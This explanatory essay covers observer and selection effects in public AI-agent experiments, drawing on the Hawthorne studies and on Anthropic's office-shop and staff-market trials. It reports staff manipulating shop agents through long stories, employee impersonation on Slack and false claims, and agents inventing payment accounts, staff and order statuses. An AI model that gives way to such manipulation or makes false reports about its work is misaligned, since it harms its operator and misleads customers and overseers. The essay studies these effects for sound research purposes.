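# Unrepresentative participants and observer effects in public experiments with AI agents

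## How knowing about an experiment changes the people in it

In the spring of 2025, a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, ran a small snack shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers over the office chat system. The customers were Anthropic employees who knew the shop was a test. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of the trial, describes them as "not entirely typical customers" and reports that they tried to get the model to misbehave as soon as they could chat with it.

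An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and a memory, so that it can act over days or weeks instead of only answering questions. In an agent field experiment, developers put their agent in charge of something real, such as a shop, a budget or a social media account, and let other people deal with it. They want to know how well the agent performs, which for a business mostly means whether it makes money. They also want to know how readily people can talk it into acting against its instructions or its operator's interest. Both results depend on who took part and what those people wanted, as well as on the agent.

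A counterparty is anyone who deals with the agent under study, such as a customer, supplier, viewer or correspondent, and may itself be another agent. A counterparty's motive matters more than its role. An ordinary customer wants the good or service and has no interest in the experiment. A prober tries to make the agent fail or misbehave, for fun, for a story, for a prize, or because someone assigned the task. A helper assists the agent because it is an experiment, for instance by getting it unstuck or donating to its cause. A curious visitor comes mainly to see the AI and may buy something while there. These types overlap, since someone who buys a drink may then try to get the next one free. They also don't cover everyone. A swindler who wants free stock and doesn't care whether an AI or a person runs the shop belongs to ordinary commerce as much as to any experiment.

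If a shop run by an AI agent loses money, the agent may be a poor shopkeeper, or its customers may have been unusually hard on it, and nobody can tell which from the accounts alone. Since the 1950s, social scientists have used the term "Hawthorne effect" for a related concern, that people change their behaviour because they know someone is studying them. The experiments that gave the effect its name are much weaker evidence for it than their reputation suggests.

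### What happened at Hawthorne

In 1924 the National Research Council began testing whether better lighting made workers more productive at the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric telephone equipment factory near Chicago. According to the textbook account, output rose with every change in the lighting, even when the experimenters dimmed the lamps again, so the cause must have been the attention the workers received rather than the light. For decades nobody could check this account, because most scholars believed the data no longer existed. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found the records in a Milwaukee library and a Boston archive and analysed them.

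The design was untidy. Three departments took part, and the women in them mostly assembled relays (switches in the telephone exchange that operated as a caller dialled) or wound coils of wire. From November 1924 to April 1925 the experimenters varied the artificial light in all three departments. From February 1926 they varied it in only one, though they kept recording output in the other two until the end of that summer. For the last phase they moved that one department's workers behind blacked-out windows and lowered the light in steps from 11.5 foot-candles to 1.4. (A foot-candle is about the light that one candle throws on a surface a foot away; the original lamps gave four.) They held the lowest level for a single day, then raised the light again and ended the experiment in April 1927. The workers learned of each change at the start of the new period.

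Taken alone, the first year fits the legend. Output rose to about 10 percent above its starting level while the experiment ran and fell back when it paused, in a factory where output per worker was growing by about 1.4 percent a year. The second round undermines that account. Output in the experimental room peaked at around 20 percent above the baseline, but it also rose substantially in the two rooms where the experimenters had stopped changing the lighting. All three rooms then slowed down in the summer, as they had the summer before.

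The supposed jump in output after each lighting change was a day-of-the-week effect. Staff altered the lamps on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so every change took effect on a Monday. Output was always very low on Saturdays, so it rose sharply between the last working day under the old lighting and the first under the new. Levitt and List found an identical rise on Mondays when the lighting had stayed the same.

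Levitt and List's regressions, which allow for weather, holidays, defective parts and time trends, show no statistically significant response on the day of a lighting change or the day after. One estimate does favour a Hawthorne effect, with output 3 to 4 percent higher while experiments were under way than before they began. It disappears once the regression also controls for the particular room and month, so output in the experimental room may have been growing for some unrelated reason. Levitt and List also compared the effects of artificial light and daylight, since the workers knew that the experimenters controlled only the lamps. If experimental attention mattered, output should have followed artificial light more closely than daylight. It did so only slightly. A one-standard-deviation change in artificial light moved output by less than one percent, and only one of the two versions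 of the estimate was statistically significant. They called the remarkable patterns in earlier accounts "entirely fictional" but allowed that a subtler effect might exist, and they kept both conclusions in the journal version (Levitt and List, 2011). Izawa, French and Hedge (2011), in *Shining New Light on the Hawthorne Illumination Experiments*, used another archive, at Cornell University. They found an effect of lighting on output in the first sequence of the first experiment but in no later one, and judged all three experiments seriously flawed.

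The studies owe at least as much of their fame to the next experiment, which ran from April 1927 to June 1932. Five women at a time assembled relays in a separate test room while researchers changed their rest breaks, hours and working week over 24 periods. According to *The Hawthorne defect*, a later critique, the researchers had first measured the five for two weeks at their ordinary benches without their knowledge. This gave them a true unobserved baseline, which many later studies have lacked. But the move to the test room changed much more than the women's knowledge that they were being watched.

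*Was There a Hawthorne Effect?* (Jones, 1992) lists other changes that came with the Hawthorne relay experiment: a smaller room, more even lighting, fans in summer, fewer kinds of relay to assemble and more freedom to talk. From week 8, the women's pay depended on the output of their own small group instead of the average of the whole plant. There was no control group. In week 40, two new workers replaced two women who had been averaging about 52 relays an hour, and over the following years the newcomers averaged 69.5 and 73. These figures come from different periods, so they aren't directly comparable, but the change of workers probably explains part of the rise in the room's output.

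Jones looked for a shift in output in the weeks when conditions changed, after allowing for the direct effects of rest breaks, illness, heat waves and many other factors. He tried a narrow definition of a change, which covers the 24 weeks that opened a new period, and a broad one, which covers 88 weeks. Some of the estimates for the five women are positive and others negative, and in his simplest model only negative ones are statistically significant. He concluded that there was "slender or no evidence" of a Hawthorne effect in the relay room. He left open the possibility that the effect lay in the whole five-year arrangement rather than in the separate changes, but in that case the room supplies only one observation, which is too few to test the idea. Doubts about the effect predate his study. *The Hawthorne effect*, in Scientific American, traces them to Henry Landsberger, who argued in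 1958 that the effect originated in the bias of the people who proposed it.

### How large the effect is elsewhere

Later studies have found some evidence of the Hawthorne effect, even though the founding experiment was poor. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, searched across the sciences for studies designed specifically to detect or measure it. They found 19, all but one in the health sciences. In some, people answered questions about their own behaviour and the researchers checked whether that behaviour then changed. In others, the researchers watched people at work or made them aware of the study. Twelve of the 19 gave at least some statistically significant evidence of an effect.

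Across the fourteen studies with a yes-or-no outcome, the pooled odds ratio was 1.17 (95 percent confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). If half of a group would do something anyway, this means that about 54 percent do it under study. The randomised trials, which have the strongest design, gave only 1.06, and the interval (0.98 to 1.14) includes 1, which would mean no effect. Studies of people who were under observation or knew about the research gave 1.21 (1.03 to 1.41). McCambridge and colleagues urged caution with all the pooled figures because the studies had so little in common, and they doubted that there was a single Hawthorne effect to measure. Any effect seems to depend heavily on the task and the setting. In *Research participation effects*, McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014) proposed the title phrase as a broader concept that would connect several well-known biases.

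A vaccination trial shows how easily such an effect can go unnoticed. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, describe testing whether posters and pamphlets in doctors' waiting rooms increased the uptake of flu vaccine. Uptake rose in both arms, while public health data indicated a fall. They suspected a Hawthorne effect, though they had not designed the trial to find one. Comparing the arms could not have revealed the effect, because it would have been present in both. A company faces the same problem if it tests two versions of a shopkeeping agent on the same customers and those customers know about the experiment. It may rank the versions correctly and still misjudge how either would do with the public.

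These effects are small, mostly a few percentage points. If agent field experiments had no larger distortions, a shop's accounts would need only a modest correction.

### What participants think the experiment is for

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that people who know they are in an experiment try to work out what it is for and then act to suit. He began with how much people will do once they have agreed to take part. When the experimenter asked some acquaintances for a favour and then requested five push-ups, they wanted to know why, whereas a similar group who had agreed to take part in a short experiment typically asked where to do them.

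In another pilot, Orne looked for a task so tedious that people would give it up. He gave each subject about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to perform on every sheet, and told them to keep working until the experimenter came back. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the subjects did. In a harsher version, subjects had a card with instructions to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. They still tended to carry on for hours, and afterwards they interpreted the task as an endurance test or something similar. Orne called this work highly informal, and each group had three or four subjects, so the pilots illustrate his argument more than they prove it.

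Orne's explanation was that volunteers want the study to succeed and want to be a "good subject", so they look for its hypothesis. Demand characteristics are the cues from which they infer it: campus rumours, the wording of the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner, the room, and the procedure itself. In an earlier study, Orne had found the predicted effect only in subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. A test at Hawthorne, which Jones takes from the main 1939 account of the studies, fits this explanation. An electrician pretended to change the lighting but only swapped the bulbs for others of equal power, and the women then commented on which level of light they preferred.

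Orne suspected that cues produce the most compliance when they convey an experiment's purpose without making it obvious. A subject who fully realizes what the experimenter hopes to see may try so hard to be honest that they bias the result in the opposite direction.

A shop with an AI in charge is full of such cues. A company has given a machine control of money and invited people to see what happens, and many of them will conclude that the point is to find out where it breaks. A prober who spends an hour trying to extract a free drink for that reason harms the shop while believing they are helping the experimenters, and may be an example of Orne's good subject. If the invitation had asked whether an AI could run a shop profitably, some of the same people might have paid full price and left a tip. This extrapolates from Orne's work, which studied people taking instructions from an experimenter,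 not people shopping for themselves. But it would explain how one experiment can produce both probers and helpers, and it makes the wording of the invitation part of the experimental conditions. Researchers can bound the size of demand effects, though a bound obtained with one invitation need not hold for another.

### Novelty

People also respond to things because they are new. This novelty effect fades as they get used to the thing. Researchers have not always distinguished it from the Hawthorne effect; McCambridge and colleagues note that novelty is prominent in some uses of the term "Hawthorne effect" and absent from many others. The two differ in how long they can last. Customers can know that a company is recording their purchases for as long as the recording goes on, but the fun of asking a machine for something absurd should wear off.

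If there had been a novelty effect at Hawthorne, output would have risen in the weeks after each change and then declined. Jones plotted the part of output that his models could not explain against the number of weeks since the last change and found no such pattern. In one model, output was slightly lower than expected in the early weeks.

How fast novelty fades in an agent experiment depends on whether the same people keep coming back. An office has a fairly fixed population, and after some weeks most of those who wanted to play with the shopkeeper will have done so. A shop on a busy street gets new visitors every day, and its sales may stay inflated as long as first-timers keep arriving, so a long trial does not by itself solve the problem. AI-run businesses in general are also becoming less novel. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported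 that the office experiment had led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year. Sales at the first such shop may therefore be a poor guide to sales at later ones.

### Where the comparison with Hawthorne breaks down

The lesson of Hawthorne applies in part to experiments with AI agents. People who know about a study may behave differently, by an amount that varies with the task, and an experimenter who ignores this will misread the results. But the Hawthorne researchers measured the workers, whose own behavior might have changed. In an agent field experiment, researchers measure the agent while the people around it change. Those people are part of the agent's working conditions, as the lighting was part of the workers'.

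The direction of the effect also tends to differ. The women at Hawthorne supposedly worked harder because of the attention, whereas people who deal with an AI agent often become less cooperative, at least towards the agent, and try things on it that they would not try on a shop assistant. The effect can be much larger too. A relay took about a minute to assemble, and no amount of attention could have made a worker ten times as fast, but a customer who persuades an AI shopkeeper to sell expensive goods far below cost can wipe out the profit from a week of normal sales in one conversation. Finally, the participants at Hawthorne were employees in their workplace, while many agent experiments are open to anyone interested, so the participants select themselves.

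*People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) provides experimental evidence that people treat an opponent differently depending on what they believe it is. The researchers recruited 1,395 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a service that supplies paid study participants, and had them compete in an auction in 1,033 pairs, some with another person and some with an AI agent. Participants escalated against a rival labelled human and held back against one labelled an optimising machine. They all knew they were in a study, so the result concerns beliefs about the opponent, not awareness of being observed. The researchers also ran the conditions in blocks over about six weeks, starting with the sessions in which participants knew for certain that they faced a human, so the groups they recruited may have differed. The participants went easier on the machine, whereas Anthropic's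 employees went harder on theirs, so a label can change behaviour in either direction, probably depending in large part on what people stand to gain by pushing their opponent.

A model may also suspect that it is being tested and act differently as a result. This change in the agent can occur even when all the customers are ordinary people who don't know about the experiment.

### A formula for the bias

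It helps to write down exactly what the wrong crowd does to an average. Let k stand for a type of counterparty. Let s_k be the share of type k in the experiment and d_k its share in ordinary use, so that each set of shares adds up to one. Let y_k be the average outcome of a conversation with type k, for instance the profit in dollars, which may differ between the experiment and ordinary use. The bias is the average outcome in the experiment minus the average outcome in ordinary use:

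bias = sum of s_k × y_k(experiment) − sum of d_k × y_k(ordinary use)

Now subtract and add the same quantity, the sum of d_k × y_k(experiment). This is the average that the shop would have earned if the ordinary mix of people had come but had behaved as people do in the experiment. Rearranged, the bias is:

bias = sum of (s_k − d_k) × y_k(experiment) + sum of d_k × [y_k(experiment) − y_k(ordinary use)]

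The sum containing s_k − d_k is the composition effect, the part of the bias that arises because the experiment attracts a different mix of people. The sum containing the difference between the two outcomes is the behaviour effect, the part that arises because the same people act differently when they know it is an experiment. Demographers and labour economists split differences between averages in much the same way.

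Suppose a shop run by an AI agent earns $2 from each conversation with an ordinary customer and loses $10 on each conversation with a prober, wherever the conversation takes place. If a fraction p of the conversations are with probers, the shop earns an average of 2 − 12p dollars per conversation, so it breaks even when p is one in six. With the same agent, prices and weaknesses, it loses $1.60 per conversation when 30 percent are with probers and earns $1.88 when 1 percent are. Using the first average to estimate the second gives a bias of −$3.48. All of this bias is a composition effect, because both types of people behave the same way in the two settings.

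Suppose that ordinary customers, because they know about the test, ask for discounts they would never request elsewhere and bring in $1.50 instead of $2. The experimental shop now loses $1.95 a conversation, and the bias grows to −$3.83. The formula attributes about −$3.34 of that to composition and −$0.50 to behaviour (the sum differs slightly because of rounding). This split depends on which shares are used to weight the change in behaviour. Using the experiment's shares instead of the ordinary ones gives −$3.48 for composition and −$0.35 for behaviour, with the same total. When the two crowds differ this much, a study should state which version it uses.

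Helpers bias the results in the opposite direction from probers. In the invented shop, a helper who brings in $10 of profit cancels the loss from one prober, so an experiment with many of both could show a believable average only because their effects offset each other.

How the analyst defines the types matters more than the choice of weights. An employee who would just buy lunch from an ordinary shop might try to trick this one because it is an experiment. If "prober" describes what people do during the trial, this employee increases the share of probers, and the loss falls under composition. If the types describe who people are (staff, journalists, passers-by), the mix has not changed, and the whole loss falls under behaviour. The total is the same, but the remedies differ. Recruiting a more typical crowd reduces bias from who attends but does little about bias from what people know, since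 the typical crowd would also know about the experiment. To separate the two effects as defined above, the analyst has to sort people by the type they would have been in ordinary use, which can seldom be determined from the record of the experiment.

Most of the other quantities are just as hard to obtain. A good set of chat logs can give s_k and y_k(experiment) if researchers can identify each participant's type from what that person wrote. The logs can't give d_k or y_k(ordinary use), which have to come from shops, call centres and websites where people did not come to see an experiment.

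For manipulability, the outcome is whether the agent gave way, and the result depends greatly on whether one divides by conversations or by attempts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent gives way to one attempt in five. If 30 percent of participants are probers, each making one attempt, it gives way in 6 percent of all conversations. With 1 percent probers, it gives way in 0.2 percent. The rate per conversation falls thirtyfold, although the agent is equally weak in both cases. The rate per attempt stays at one in five, so it is the better measure of the agent itself. However, differences in skill can bias this rate too, because people who build language models for a living are likely to know more ways to mislead one than a shoplifter does.

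All of this assumes that one person's conversation doesn't affect anyone else's, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which reports a set of large randomised experiments at an online retailer, considers whether customers who received the AI tools might alter search results for everyone else or pass information to customers who had not received them. It roughly estimates that treated users were only a small fraction of the platform's relevant users, which would limit these effects. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a shop where all the customers share one refrigerator and one chat channel.

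If a single prober persuades the invented agent to cut its prices for everybody, an ordinary conversation might lose $1 instead of earning $2. The experimental shop, with its 30 percent probers, would then lose $3.70 a conversation. The formula still balances, but it counts the shop's losses on ordinary customers as a behaviour effect, although those customers did nothing unusual and paid the listed price. Reweighting also fails. Applying the experimental averages to the ordinary mix of 1 percent probers predicts a loss of $1.09 a conversation. That is right if one successful prober is enough to bring prices down in ordinary use too, but if none ever succeeds there, the shop earns $1.88 a conversation. The result depends on how often someone brings the prices down and how long they stay down, and neither can be worked out from the shares of conversations.

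## Company staff as customers: Anthropic's office shop

Customers of Anthropic's office shop shared a refrigerator and a chat channel. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, ran the shop with Anthropic for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The shopkeeper was Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius. Its developers told it to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

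Claudius could search the web, keep notes, and chat with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It also had an email tool for ordering stock, but the tool couldn't send real emails. Andon Labs stood in for the wholesalers, though Claudius was not told this, and Andon employees restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. The supply side was also unusual because the wholesaler was a partner in the experiment, and a real one might have taken advantage of a careless buyer.

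Most of the shop's problems came through Slack, where customers could argue with the agent, which they can't do with an ordinary vending machine. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast interview with the two founders of Andon Labs, Axel Backlund called the chat channel by far the biggest difference from Vending-Bench, the company's simulation of a vending business, partly because it attracted adversarial messages.

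Anthropic's employees hurt the shop's finances, but they also provided evidence of one of the agent's strengths. They asked for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances, and Claudius refused. Anthropic called them "not entirely typical customers" when it described these refusals. People buying a snack don't make such requests, so Anthropic would have learned very little about this kind of resistance from ordinary customers.

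### Which failures needed mischievous customers

The discounts depended most on who the customers were. Staff talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and it then let many other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' other founder, recalled in The Cognitive Revolution interview that one person got free chips by claiming to be very poor and to have lost their food stamps. A customer in a public shop might have meant this, but in an AI company's office it was almost certainly a test.

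Backlund said that Claudius usually withstood a trick of one or two messages but always ended up believing a story built up over ten or more. This makes the success rate per attempt harder to use as a measure of how easily an agent is manipulated. An employee with the shop open in a chat window can spend ten messages on a joke between meetings, while someone who wants a drink probably won't. If long attempts succeed far more often than short ones, two crowds can make the same number of attempts on the same agent and have very different success rates.

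Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, which hurt the shop even though no customer had to trick Claudius to get it. An employee pointed out that Anthropic employees made up 99 percent of its customers. By that figure, the discount cut prices by almost a quarter across the whole shop. The same offer would have cost an ordinary shop almost nothing, because hardly any of its customers would have qualified. After the conversation, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

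Both the customers and Claudius contributed to the shop's losses on tungsten cubes. An employee asked for a cube as a joke, colleagues joined in, and Claudius was soon selling what it called "specialty metal items". But Claudius also quoted prices for the cubes without finding out what they cost, and it would presumably have done the same with any unfamiliar product that a customer sincerely wanted. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. The office fad made this loss much larger, since the same carelessness with soft drinks loses only cents at a time.

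Other failures would have happened with any customers, because nobody tricked Claudius into them. For a while, it told people to send their payments to a Venmo account that it had made up. It also raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

Customers also don't seem to have started the trial's strangest episode. On 31 March Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and by the next morning it was promising to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what set this off. Andon Labs' founders linked it to Backlund's curt replies as restocker. Petersson also recalled that someone in the office asked whether it was an April Fool's joke, and that Claudius then adopted that explanation and went back to normal. If he is right, a customer's question ended the episode by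 accident.

Someone offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online in the United States, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic counts this as a lucrative opportunity that the agent ignored, but the customer's motive is unknown. The customer may have been a Scot who missed the drink, but could also have been testing whether Claudius would notice an easy profit, or offering a disguised gift to a struggling shop. The episode is decent evidence about the agent's judgement, since nothing in its reply suggests that it doubted the offer, but it is poor evidence about how much money the shop lost, because a tester might never have paid.

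The office was also an unusual market. Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, and it continued after a customer pointed this out. A competent shopkeeper would have dropped the product, but few shops compete with free drinks, and one that does will mostly sell things people can't get free nearby. This may have pushed Claudius towards special orders, which were harder to price than snacks and more fun for customers to play with. Its profit or loss would therefore be a weak guide to how a shop elsewhere would do, even if every customer had been sincere.

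Staff also gave Claudius a lot of advice. The customers who questioned the employee discount and the Coke Zero were trying to improve the business, and another suggested taking pre-orders for special items, which Claudius turned into a service called Custom Concierge. Ordinary shoppers rarely give a shop this kind of help. The first phase lost money despite it, and nobody has published an estimate of what the help was worth.

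### Better results and tired customers

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. Better tools let it see what it had paid for each item in stock, compare suppliers in a web browser, look up its past dealings with customers and collect payment before placing an order. The developers also made it research the price and delivery time of any newly requested product before quoting either, which led to higher prices, longer waits and more realistic promises.

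Claudius also began working with two other agents. Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise. Seymour Cash acted as chief executive, set sales targets and ruled on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of items given away halved. The business began to make money, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on.

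Seymour Cash, the shop's chief executive, refused more than a hundred requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour Cash.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, new models and tools made the shop profitable. Anthropic says better prompts reduced the unwise discounts, but it also helped that staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. The company noticed that internal red-teaming (deliberate attacks meant to expose weaknesses) eventually slowed down, and that an AI-run business in the office had come to seem normal. At least part of the improvement may therefore have come from changes in the customers' behavior.

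Staff replaced haggling with more inventive tricks. One employee asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one person claimed without evidence that a whole section of the company had backed "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. The same person then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius accepted the claim and announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to step in.

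None of these would necessarily have shown up as a discount. The number of discounts could fall because staff had found better games, even if the agent was still about as easy to fool.

### Separating the agent from its customers

The number of discounts is the number of requests multiplied by the share that Claudius grants. An 80 percent fall could mean that staff asked as often as before and Claudius granted requests at a fifth of its former rate, or that Claudius granted the same share and staff asked a fifth as often. It could also mean that both the requests and the rate of granting them dropped by about 55 percent. Anthropic published no count of requests, so its figure fits all three cases equally well. Anthropic also didn't say whether the 80 percent refers to discounts per week or per sale, which matters because the business was growing.

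The chief executive's refusals alone would have removed about 11 percent of the concessions that Claudius proposed, far less than the 80 percent fall. Most of the fall must have happened before requests reached Seymour Cash, because customers pressed less, Claudius proposed less, or the concessions took some other form. This calculation is rough, since the requests concerned all kinds of lenient treatment and not just discounts.

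Discounts fell by 80 percent and refunds tripled, but without the starting numbers nobody can tell whether Claudius became less generous overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop used to give 100 discounts and 40 refunds a month. These changes would have left it with 20 discounts and 120 refunds. The total number of concessions would be the same, and a refund usually costs more than a discount.

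Some of the improvement clearly came from the agent. Anthropic says that Claudius got much better at good-faith dealings, such as finding an item, setting a price with a margin and completing the sale. Customers getting bored with testing the agent can't explain that, because the customers in these dealings were never testing it. Even the cubes became profitable in some versions, which got easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave the logos itself. That gain came from the new equipment, which would have helped a human shopkeeper too.

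The opening of new shops partly tests whether boredom among staff explains most of the recovery. Employees outside San Francisco had felt left out, so Anthropic added machines in New York and London, as well as a second one in San Francisco. Staff in New York and London should have been less bored with the shop than their San Francisco colleagues, so if boredom was the main explanation, losing weeks should have returned when they joined. Anthropic's profit chart, which combines all the locations, shows losing weeks becoming rarer as the phase progressed. This is only weak evidence in the agent's favour, because the newcomers may already have followed the jokes on Slack for months, and a bad start in London could disappear in a total that San Francisco dominated. Separate accounts for each machine would have made this a much better test.

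Staff may also have stopped haggling because it no longer worked. In that case, it would be correct to credit the better agent with the drop in requests. A firm agent might also teach customers at a new shop to stop asking. But if Anthropic's employees stopped because they were bored, the same drop might not occur there, since new customers wouldn't already be bored. The published account doesn't include enough information to tell which explanation is right.

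Merchandise biased the second phase in the opposite direction. Staff wanted T-shirts, hats and other custom goods, many of which earned a decent profit, and the most popular custom product was a stress ball with Anthropic's name on it. Few shops can sell goods with an employer's logo to that employer's own staff. The agents also needed a lot of human support. People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and sometimes rescued the agents from awkward situations with customers, so the profits depended on their work as well as the agents'.

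The developers could have made a cleaner comparison by running the old agent alongside the new one and randomly assigning the same tired staff to each. Failing that, they could have replayed the first phase's Slack messages to the newer agent and counted how often it gave in, although this would not show how staff would have answered its refusals. Anthropic presented the project as a free-form experiment and kept changing the set-up, so the two phases have no clear boundary. This was a sensible way to improve a shop, but it makes the effect of each change hard to separate from the effects of time passing.

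### How long the probing lasted

Interest in tricking the machine seems to have lasted at least five months at Anthropic, considerably longer than one might expect in an office where the same people see it every day. Claudius had been in business since at least March. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), published at the end of August, covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and companies close to the field. It reports that on most days every deployment still saw several attempts to fool the agent or otherwise make it misbehave. In December, Anthropic reported that its internal red-teaming had slowed.

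Both observations are impressions without published counts, and the other machines were presumably newer than the first. Still, a month-long trial like the first phase probably falls entirely within the period of heavy probing.

Petersson, who runs the company that built the machine, later gave the fading a more flattering description. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that after six months the machine "was doing so well that it started to become a bit boring", and that by June 2026 he didn't think humans could do much better. It probably became boring both because it no longer made entertaining mistakes and because everybody had already tried their best joke on it.

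According to the same article, about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune got access to a similar Andon Labs agent, Vendo, before a conference in 2026 and immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a request backed by a forged letter on hotel stationery. The volume of requests caused more trouble than the tricks did. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made and then bought everything in a rush the night before the event. Journalists have their own reasons to look for a failure, but their behaviour fits the idea that novelty wears off separately for each group.

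### Staff in other offices

Anthropic's employees may not have been unusually mischievous, since Andon Labs' report describes frequent probing at every deployment. The report covers seven machines that served more than 500 people and ran on six different language models. It attributes the probing to a general interest among staff at AI laboratories and technology companies. The report names no companies, but Andon Labs' installations to that date included the ones at Anthropic, so the sample isn't independent.

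The founders named one other example, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, where staff also tried to jailbreak their machine (talk it into breaking its rules). It ran on the company's own model, Grok. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Petersson said the conversations at the two companies were pretty similar but differed in style. He said Grok seemed harder to jailbreak, so people perhaps made more sophisticated attempts, while Claude was more emotional and its customers treated it more like a pet or mascot. This was his impression, and he had no figures for it.

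If he is right, the agent partly determines who interacts with it. The formula for the bias treats the mix of counterparties as fixed, but a stubborn agent may attract expert attackers and an excitable one may attract jokers. Apart from any difference in skill, two models could then get different results in the same office because they drew different kinds of attention. This also applies to Project Vend, where the newer models may have changed what staff found amusing to try.

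A few people could be responsible for the constant probing. The seven machines have 500 users, or about 70 per machine. If each machine counts as one deployment, three or four people could account for the "several attempts a day" while the rest use the shop normally. Andon Labs does not report the number of ordinary conversations, so the share of probers is unknown.

A few people can still dominate the accounts. One agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 launched a Happy Hour to increase sales and priced everything at $1, including special orders. One customer ordered a Tesla Cybertruck. Another agreed to buy 1,000 credits worth $50 each for $1 apiece, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of his new $50,000 balance. The agent calculated that Happy Hour had brought in $40 against goods costing roughly $493,000. That cost is about 35 times the total sales of all seven machines, which Andon Labs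 put at a little over $14,000.

The agent invented the promotion itself, and bargain hunters in any shop would have bought whatever they could for a dollar. But ordering a Cybertruck from a vending machine is a joke, so most of the theoretical loss came from people who were playing. After someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders, so the loss never occurred. A person at Andon Labs also had to approve every final purchase. This safeguard counteracted the bias from probing, since it kept customers' most extreme successes out of the accounts. A shop with less mischievous customers but no supervision might have lost more money.

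In another attack in the report, someone set up a Slack profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. Fraudsters impersonate staff at real companies too, and the agent would have been vulnerable whoever the customers were, because its software showed it only a person's name. But an employee already had access to the company's Slack, knew whose name carried authority, and could expect colleagues to laugh, whereas a fraudster would have had to gain that access and knowledge and would have risked prosecution.

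Andon Labs also noticed that people were helping the agents. None of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its own team intervened regularly. Reminding an agent that it was supposed to make money could offset the stream of exploitative requests, and both Andon Labs' employees and well-meaning customers sometimes did this. A log that shows an agent returning to sensible behavior may therefore reflect a person's reminder rather than the agent's own judgment. Some of the most striking falsehoods in the report were answers to Andon Labs' own staff. When Petersson asked who made sure that prices were fair, an agent running on one of OpenAI's open models invented a pricing team with four named members. Few customers would ask that, but any of them might ask where their order was, and the agents gave false answers to that question too.

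The founders disagreed about how much all this matters. Petersson thought the machines in AI laboratories were probably a less realistic test than the simulation, in which other language models played the suppliers and had no instructions to be hostile. Backlund wasn't sure, because he expected people to mess with any language model they could chat with. Petersson replied that the simulation would be the better guide if nobody knew a language model was running the machine. They were describing different deployments. A shop that hides its AI would avoid many attempts to probe it, but one that advertises its AI might not. Testing Backlund's prediction would require evidence from customers who came for something other than the AI.

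### A staff market with little to attack

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) also recruited from the company's own staff. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco volunteered to let Claude trade their belongings. Each had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted to bargain. Agents then negotiated with one another on Slack, and the volunteers could not intervene. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

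Anthropic calls the participants a "self-selected participant pool", and jokes that it needed people with a "possibly abnormal willingness" to let AI influence their lives. When it asked them whether they would pay for such a service, 46 percent said yes. These were volunteers from an AI company who had just enjoyed an experiment their employer had paid for, so the figure is not a reliable forecast of demand.

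Another finding is much more reliable. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once and told nobody which was real until after a survey. In two copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Both differences are statistically significant. Participants didn't notice, and rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair.

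The participants were as unrepresentative as those in Project Vend, but each was randomly assigned a model, so their enthusiasm for AI can't explain why one model did better. It could still affect the size of the gap, since other people would trade different goods and give different instructions. Anthropic urges some caution about the prices because the sales that took place were not a random sample of possible sales. Project Vend had no randomized comparison, so its second phase is harder to interpret even though it ran for much longer.

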